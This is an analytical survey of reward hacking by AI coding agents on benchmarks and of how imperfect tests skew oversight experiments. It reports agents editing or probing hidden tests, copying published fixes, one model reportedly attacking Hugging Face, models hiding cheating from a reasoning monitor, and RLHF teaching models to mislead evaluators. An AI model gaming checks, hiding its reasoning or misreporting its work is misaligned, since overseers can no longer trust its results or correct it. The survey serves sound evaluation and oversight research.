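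Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as proof that the agent violated the specification. That is hard to dispute when the tests contradict each other, because no program can pass them all without cheating. It is less certain when only one expected answer was changed. The researchers kept an altered SWE-bench test only if both the developer's patch and an empty patch failed it. This shows that the test conflicts with the developer's patch, but not necessarily with the task description. If the altered test only requires different wording in an error message that the description never mentions, an agent that complies hasn't broken any stated requirement. The 54% for contradictory tests is therefore more reliable evidence of cheating than the 76% for tests with one changed answer.

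With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contest problems under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. According to a table of METR's 2025 results that Rogero reprints, a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended.

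Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites METR's finding from early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, another programming benchmark. But his survey found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. The rate depends heavily on the tasks, the instructions and what the environment allows, so evaluators can't correct a model's score by subtracting a single cheating rate.

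### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's method fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the task length *t* increases:

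$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

The chance is 50% when $a = b\log_2 t$, so the time horizon is $2^{a/b}$. Because *a*/*b* is an exponent, small changes in the curve can change the estimate a lot. The estimate depends heavily on the results of long tasks, but according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

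| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, the tasks and the runs are the same.

Each method of estimating what the model could do without cheating relies on a guess about the runs in which it cheated. Scoring those runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved any of the tasks honestly, and scoring them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as it did in its honest runs on tasks of similar length, which seems optimistic if models cheat more when they are stuck. Leaving them out also removed all the data for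 several of the long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is very wide.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to give the model a job, since a program that exploits the grader usually leaves the job undone. But even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

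### Finding the published fix

In another of METR's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and the answer it submitted may well have been right. Similarly, when an agent copies a developer's published fix, the code is usually correct, so a pass is not a false acceptance. But a pass obtained in either way does not show that the model can solve such problems itself.

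In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post for the code-editor company Cursor, Jain estimates how often this happens. He had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 on its maximum setting. The auditor had no information about which attempts had passed. It found that the agent had looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and taken it from the project's stored history in 9%. In 63% of the attempts that passed, the agent had retrieved the fix.

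In one case, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the version on its machine already had the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and looked for the solution.

Jain then removed the stored history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a related benchmark, the GPT models he tested lost 1 to 4 points.

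The 63% and the drop of 14.1 points measure different things. Attempts that retrieved the fix contributed about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score (63% of 87.1). If the other attempts did equally well without the web, the model solved about three quarters of the tasks in the first group even after losing access to the fixes:

$$\frac{54.9-14.1}{54.9}\approx 74\%$$

So Opus 4.8 often looked up an answer it could have produced on its own, though some of those answers could still have come from memory. On the other hand, part of the drop may come from losing documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult.

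Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a model that competes with Claude, and in the post it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the results more credible. The percentages from the auditor are weaker evidence than the scores because Jain doesn't report checking the auditor's judgments against human judgments. He also used old copies of the benchmark environments, from before the SWE-bench team removed the later history.

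Retrieval had already affected a public ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that in June 2026 the company replaced its version of SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in the index, which averages three benchmarks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on the dropped benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's own audit had found Claude passing SWE-Bench Pro tasks by reading the answer in the stored history. But DeepSWE contains different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole change in ranking to copying.

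The limits of legitimate research are partly a matter of definition. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, distinguishes between reconstructing a future fix from the project's history and deriving one from the current code. Artificial Analysis now gives a score of zero for some kinds of retrieval, such as fetching a task's reference solution. The rules of one of its benchmarks explicitly allow an agent to read a library's documentation, or to work out the answer after searching for the solution and not finding it. An agent that retrieves the solution gets zero even if it rewrites it.

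### Hiding the tests

An agent that cannot see the tests has trouble writing code that targets them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut the cheating rate almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs that accepted a wide range of behaviour in case the tests were unusual. But hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably in part because the tests had supplied requirements that the descriptions omitted.

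Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided that loss. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests, and it did not prevent other ways of cheating. Zhong and colleagues also let agents report a faulty task and stop. With contradictory SWE-bench tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating evidently came from requiring agents to keep working on impossible tasks.

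These methods work only if the tests stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol found a way to learn about METR's hidden tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats the agent's code as a possible attack on the grader. The grading program rebuilds the software from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. Some tasks come with public test suites whose answers an agent could have copied, so the grader also uses altered versions of those tests with new answers.

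Hiding tests does nothing to prevent ordinary false acceptances. The wrong patches that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS exposed had all passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. Held-out tests are also not always a good way to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let agents work on contest problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then looked for cheating with held-out tests and an AI judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

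### Sealing the environment

Blocking the web and removing later history prevent the most common kinds of retrieval, and Jain's before-and-after scores are the best available measurement of the effect. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, reports that all four agent benchmarks the company used were open to retrieval in some way. After removing the leaked history, Poolside checked its models' runs with an AI judge and human reviewers and found no significant cheating. Poolside was assessing its own models, but it describes more checking than many developers do.

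Sealing can be incomplete. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking GitHub and hiding the original history, but warns that these fixes may not cover everything. According to Rogero, when the Qwen Team blocked some ways of reaching GitHub during training, its agents tried others. In the most serious case he describes, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their evaluation.

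A sealed environment also measures a narrower skill, because programmers normally look things up. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this. A score with open access measures how well an agent finishes a job using everything it can find, which may be what a customer wants to know, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent would fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### Reading the transcripts

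The third remedy is to read the record of what the agent did. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators mostly give the job to another model. Every pass on a contradictory test in *ImpossibleBench* is a violation, so its transcripts can be used to test such monitors. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

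In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to make Django stop relying on two outdated setting names. The altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. The agent complied and explained that this preserved backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. The agent may simply have misunderstood the task.

A monitor with this accuracy leaves many wrong labels. Suppose 30 of 100 passing programs come from cheating and the monitor catches 60% of those. It removes 18, and even with no false alarms, 12 of the remaining 82 (15%) still come from cheating. These accuracy figures are for monitors from 2025. Newer monitors may do better, but newer agents may also be harder to catch.

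Flags for reward hacking also need interpretation. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) includes a clear case of reward hacking in which an agent downloaded the original version of the test file it was supposed to write. In another flagged case, the agent's work functioned but did not match the grading criteria. The paper treats that as a fault in the task or its grader, not reward hacking.

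Baker and colleagues found that their monitor caught 95% of the cheating that affected whole test suites when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. With strong enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor could no longer detect most of it. Detection rates for monitors, like error rates for test suites, may therefore not hold for models trained against them.

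## Tests as the answer key in oversight experiments

Measuring how often a monitor or human reviewer catches bad code requires an answer key. The contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* provide an unusually reliable one, but most experiments on human judgment of AI-written code rely on ordinary tests. When a person and the tests disagree about a program, researchers count the person as wrong.

### Sandwiching

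Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asked how people could supervise an AI system that has more information about a task than they do. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of medical text that did not reliably give good medical advice. She proposed practising on cases like this before AI systems outperform everyone at everything.

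Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the design in detail. Researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

- *Non-experts* understand the task but can't do it reliably or check the model's work. They try to get good results from the model, using whatever form of help the researchers want to test.
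- *The model* has most of the knowledge the task needs but doesn't reliably use it as people want.
- *Experts* can judge the results. They stay out of the experiment until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if no human expert could check an AI system's work. If a form of help works on many tasks where experts can check the results, that is some reason to trust it on tasks where they can't. Cotra stressed that the experts should not contribute anything to training, including data.

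In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with stored answers to multiple-choice questions. Participants scored 57.2% alone on exam questions from the MMLU dataset and 75.4% when they could question a chat assistant. The assistant alone scored at most 65.6%. On questions about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult, the assistant's help raised their score from 48.6% to 76.8%.

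The trial was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person outscored the model without help. The stored answers needed some care too, since pilot runs turned up recurring formatting errors in MMLU, which its maintainers then corrected.

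### Why researchers turn to code

For programming tasks, a test suite can replace the experts. It is cheap to run, and a confident explanation doesn't change its results. Researchers can also hide the tests from the overseers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) focuses on code partly because evaluating it is less subjective than evaluating open-ended conversation.

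Code with tests fits Cotra's proposal awkwardly. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which have no adequate automatic training signal, and excluded Go because its rules determine the winner. If tests captured correctness perfectly, programming would be like Go, and developers could run the tests with little need for overseers. Overseers of code are most useful for catching faults that tests miss, but an experiment that uses those tests as its answer key will mark the faulty programs as correct.

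### How errors in the key change an overseer's score

Suppose that an AI system has written 1,000 programs, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The tests make mistakes in both directions:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong programs | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

An overseer who judges every program correctly disagrees with the tests on 140 of them, so she scores 86%. She approves 60 of the 380 programs that the tests reject, which gives her an apparent false-positive rate of 15.8%.

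For a less than perfect overseer, let *a* be her true accuracy and *e* the share of programs that the tests mislabel, here 0.14. If her errors are independent of the tests' errors, her expected score is

$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The first term covers programs that she and the tests both classify correctly. The second covers programs that both misclassify, which also count as agreement because there are only two possible verdicts. An overseer whose true accuracy is 80% scores 71.6%, and one whose true accuracy is 90% scores 78.8%.

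The better overseer still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.2. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly twice as many judgments. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If the researchers know *e*, they can solve the equation for *a* to recover the true accuracy.

This correction fails if the overseer's errors are related to the tests' errors. Suppose the overseer with 80% accuracy gets an assistant that points out the bug in each of the 80 wrong programs that pass the tests. She would have rejected 64 of them without help, and now she rejects the other 16 too. Her true accuracy rises to 81.6%, but her score falls to 70.0% because the tests label those 16 programs correct.

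If an assistant that has learned to imitate the tests persuades her to approve all 80, she judges 64 more programs wrongly, but her score goes up.

| Overseer | True accuracy | Score against the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 86.0% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 90% | 78.8% |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 80% | 71.6% |
| The same, but rejects all 80 wrong programs that pass | 81.6% | 70.0% |
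| The same, but approves all 80 | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| Shares every error of the tests | 86% | 100% |

An overseer who rejects the two-line leap-year function because it gets 1900 wrong has found a real bug, but she loses a point if the tests don't include that year. Designers who score an experiment this way could drop the assistant that found the bug in favor of one that repeats the tests' mistakes.

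### Programs trained to satisfy hurried evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tests as the answer key to study whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. RLHF rewards a model for output that people approve of, or that an automated system predicts they would approve of. The programming half of the study used contest-style problems from the APPS dataset, which has about 34 tests per problem.

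The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they watched how evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that most of the untrained model's programs passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The full APPS suite's correlation with their verdicts was 0.49.

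Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written before or after this training. They saw the problem and one program at a time, and had ten minutes to decide if the program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program on them, but they didn't see the APPS tests or know which version of the model had written the program. A program counted as correct if it passed every APPS test.

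| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that disagreed with the tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Failing programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points overall, while the share of programs that passed the APPS tests did not improve. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests.

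#### What survives if the tests are wrong

The two versions of the model wrote different programs, so the tests could have mislabeled one set more often than the other. This might explain the rise in approval of failing programs.

Suppose people hadn't become any worse at spotting wrong programs, and the whole rise came from valid programs that the tests reject and the evaluators rightly approve. Let *f* be the share of such programs among the trained model's failures. Even if evaluators approved every valid program, and none of the untrained model's failures were valid,

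$$0.296(1-f)+f=0.479, \qquad f\approx 26\%$$

The finding that the trained model's wrong programs were more convincing probably holds. For it to be false, at least a quarter of the model's failing programs would have to be correct. That seems unlikely for a model rewarded only for passing two easy tests, especially when some of its failing programs failed most of the suite.

Wrong programs that pass the tests can't affect the approval rate for failing programs, but they do inflate the share of programs counted as correct. If training on two easy tests made such programs more common, the model's true correctness may have fallen while approval rose, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

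The error rates are less reliable. Li and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed existing datasets' tests were wrong, and an evaluator who correctly rejected such a program added to the 31.3% error rate. That figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as how often people misjudge code. Errors in the tests could also have cost evaluators money, since a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it agreed with the tests and $1 if it didn't.

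Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass all the APPS tests and found that it wrote correct code more often and misled people far less. This result depends more heavily on the tests because they served as both the training reward and the answer key, so they can't show whether the model learned to exploit their gaps.

The study has other uncertainties besides errors in the answer key. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the model's training, but the p-value across them was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The approval rates for failing programs come from only about 100 problems. The model was also small and is now long out of date, so the study shows that this kind of training can mislead people but doesn't measure how often current systems do.

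### Deliberately inserted bugs

A researcher can avoid relying on tests by deliberately adding bugs to the code. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Reviewers then got credit for finding the described bug, whether or not any test would have exposed it.

The reviewers were other contractors, prompted ChatGPT, and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The comparison may understate the models' advantage, because the contractors who inserted the bugs were supposed to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three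 tries.

The researchers tested teams on a second set of programs, in which a contractor had already found a bug that ChatGPT made on its own. Each team consisted of CriticGPT and a contractor who could keep, change or delete its comments. Teams missed fewer serious problems than people working alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone. Raters preferred the teams' reviews to unaided human ones 60% of the time.

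#### What inserted bugs leave out

Inserted bugs resemble the mutants used to measure test suites, except that a person has tried to make them hard to find. Like mutants, they are imperfect stand-ins for real faults. McAleese and colleagues found the inserted bugs more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs in their second set. But that set isn't representative of natural bugs either, since it contains only bugs that somebody had noticed.

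The programs were short, and each inserted bug was something a contractor could describe in a review comment. Real faults can span several files or come from misunderstanding the task from the start, which is hard to imitate by editing one part of a finished answer. CriticGPT seems to have picked up this bias from its training, which used mostly inserted bugs. Without the search step that normally lengthened its reviews, it left out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

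The key also covers only the inserted bug. If a reviewer reports that bug and three more, people have to judge whether the other three are real. If every program in the experiment contains a bug, the results can't show how often a reviewer would reject a correct program.

#### The same critics, with tests as the key

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report an experiment that did use tests. They sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult contest problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Comments from an early critic on both solutions did not significantly help them.

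The researchers suspect that the surviving bugs were too hard for the critic to find. Another possibility is that some passing solutions were wrong, since sampling many times and keeping whatever passes also selects for errors the tests don't catch. In such a pair, an honest critic would criticize both solutions and couldn't help anyone pick the one labeled correct.

If a share *w* of the pairs were like this, the measured benefit would be 1 − *w* times its true size. If *w* were 20%, a real improvement of 10 points would be measured as 8. So errors in the key could have hidden a small benefit, but not a large one unless most of the passing solutions were wrong.

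### Newer experiments on judging code

Later studies use different models and larger programs, but their answer keys can have the same problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could judge the correctness of 492 pieces of AI-written code. Given the problem descriptions, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. The models also reviewed HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Liu and colleagues had found 18 defects in those solutions, so if a key counts all 164 as correct, a model that flags the missing brackets in the date checker is marked wrong.

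Researchers also still use inserted faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) put them into four Python files of about 77 lines each and labeled some passages as AI-generated to see how the label affects human reviewers.

People may also have trouble judging the checks themselves. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers assess AI-written assertions (checks inside the program itself). The odds of judging an assertion accurately were 2.94 times as high when it was correct as when it was incorrect. For example, if programmers recognized 80% of the correct assertions, they would recognize only about 58% of the incorrect ones. A wrong assertion used as a test mislabels programs, so having a programmer approve AI-written tests may not be enough to make a good answer key.

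#### Reviewers who see the test results

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI reviewers of patches for SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers were older or smaller models than GPT-5.4, which wrote most of the patches. The official tests served as the answer key, and 101 of 154 GPT-5.4 attempts failed them, most often because the patch left something out.

One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a certain setting. Its plausible-looking check, `in (True, False)`, still accepted 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch failed the official test. In one set, Llama-8B, the smallest reviewer, approved all nine patches with omissions when it saw only the code changes.

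On 122 other attempts, the researchers first gave reviewers an organized summary with unchecked warnings about what might be missing. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective attempts but also 62% of the acceptable ones. When the researchers next gave reviewers the official test results, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B classified all 122 correctly.

This is the case in the last row of the earlier table, where the overseer shares every error of the tests. If the official tests accepted a wrong patch, a reviewer who also accepted it was marked correct. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on what weak reviewers could do with reliable evidence, and point out that real users wouldn't have the official tests. A perfect score shows that these models could read the test results and follow them. Smaller reviewers didn't always do this, and sometimes said that the tests had failed when the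 evidence showed that they had passed.

The researchers then replaced the official results with evidence a real user could obtain. A language model wrote a test for each patch, and the system kept the test only if the unrepaired code failed it. The system then accepted patches that passed their tests and rejected those that failed. Llama-8B judged most of the patches that these and other automatic checks couldn't settle. The system reached a decision on 89% of 121 attempts, and 33% of those decisions were wrong. Rejecting every patch would have been wrong only 26% of the time, though a reviewer that does this would be useless.

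Passing a generated test was weak evidence that a patch was correct. Of the patches the system accepted because they passed one, 30% also passed the official tests, compared with 26% of all 121 attempts.

The system also rejected 21 of the 32 acceptable patches. Some of those rejections may have been right, because the official tests accept some wrong patches. If about six of the 32 were wrong, which is close to the 20% that SWE-ABS estimates, and the system rejected all six, it still rejected 15 of the 26 good ones. Errors in the tests might make the system look somewhat worse than it is, but they can't account for most of its false alarms.

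### Making the answer key more reliable

The simplest fix is to strengthen the tests and regrade the evaluators' judgments. This also works for old experiments if the researchers kept the programs and judgments, because they don't have to recruit the evaluators again.

However, the new tests help only if they don't reject too many valid programs. Suppose they catch 60 of the 80 wrong programs in the example but reject 20 more valid ones. The number of wrong labels falls from 140 to 100, and a perfect overseer scores 90%. If the tests instead reject 80 more valid programs, the number of wrong labels rises to 160 and the overseer's score drops to 84%. Over-strict tests are a real risk, as SWE-ABS first produced them for more than a tenth of its tasks.

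Researchers can also have experts review each program on which the overseer and the tests disagree. With the overseer who is 90% accurate, there are 212 such programs out of 1,000. She is right about 126 of them and the tests are right about 86. If the experts judge them all correctly, her score becomes 91.4%, which is still slightly too high because she and the tests are both wrong on 14 programs that nobody reviews. An overseer who makes exactly the same errors as the tests never triggers a review and keeps the perfect score, so the experts should also check a random sample of the programs on which the overseer and the tests agree.

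Some evidence suggests that disagreements are a good place to look for wrong labels. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who reviewed it found a serious fault 24% of the time. In a separate check without the critic, second raters marked down answers first rated flawless that heavily only 6% of the time. However, most of these tasks weren't code, and the critic's comments may have led some raters to see faults that weren't there.

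Experts can't settle every disagreement, so an overseer shouldn't gain or lose points on programs like the undecidable patches in Wang, Pradel and Liu's sample. Asking overseers for an input on which the program fails would make the remaining disputes easier to resolve, because the experts could run the program on that input and would only have to agree on the right output. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about a review's quality when they had a description of a specific bug.

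Removing underspecified tasks avoids many of these disputes but can leave an unrepresentative set. OpenAI's 2024 screening, for example, kept a much smaller share of long tasks than of short ones. An overseer's accuracy on the remaining tasks may not predict her accuracy well on long repairs with vague instructions, where she might need more help. Experimenters could instead keep the vague tasks as a separate group and test whether overseers notice what the descriptions leave out.

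Some tasks have no suitable tests to repair. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests may not suit a user's task or expertise. People can judge a web page's design better by looking at the page, and someone who asked for a data-processing program may want a summary of how it handles missing values. An oversight experiment on such tasks would need human experts to judge the results at the end, as in the original sandwiching design.
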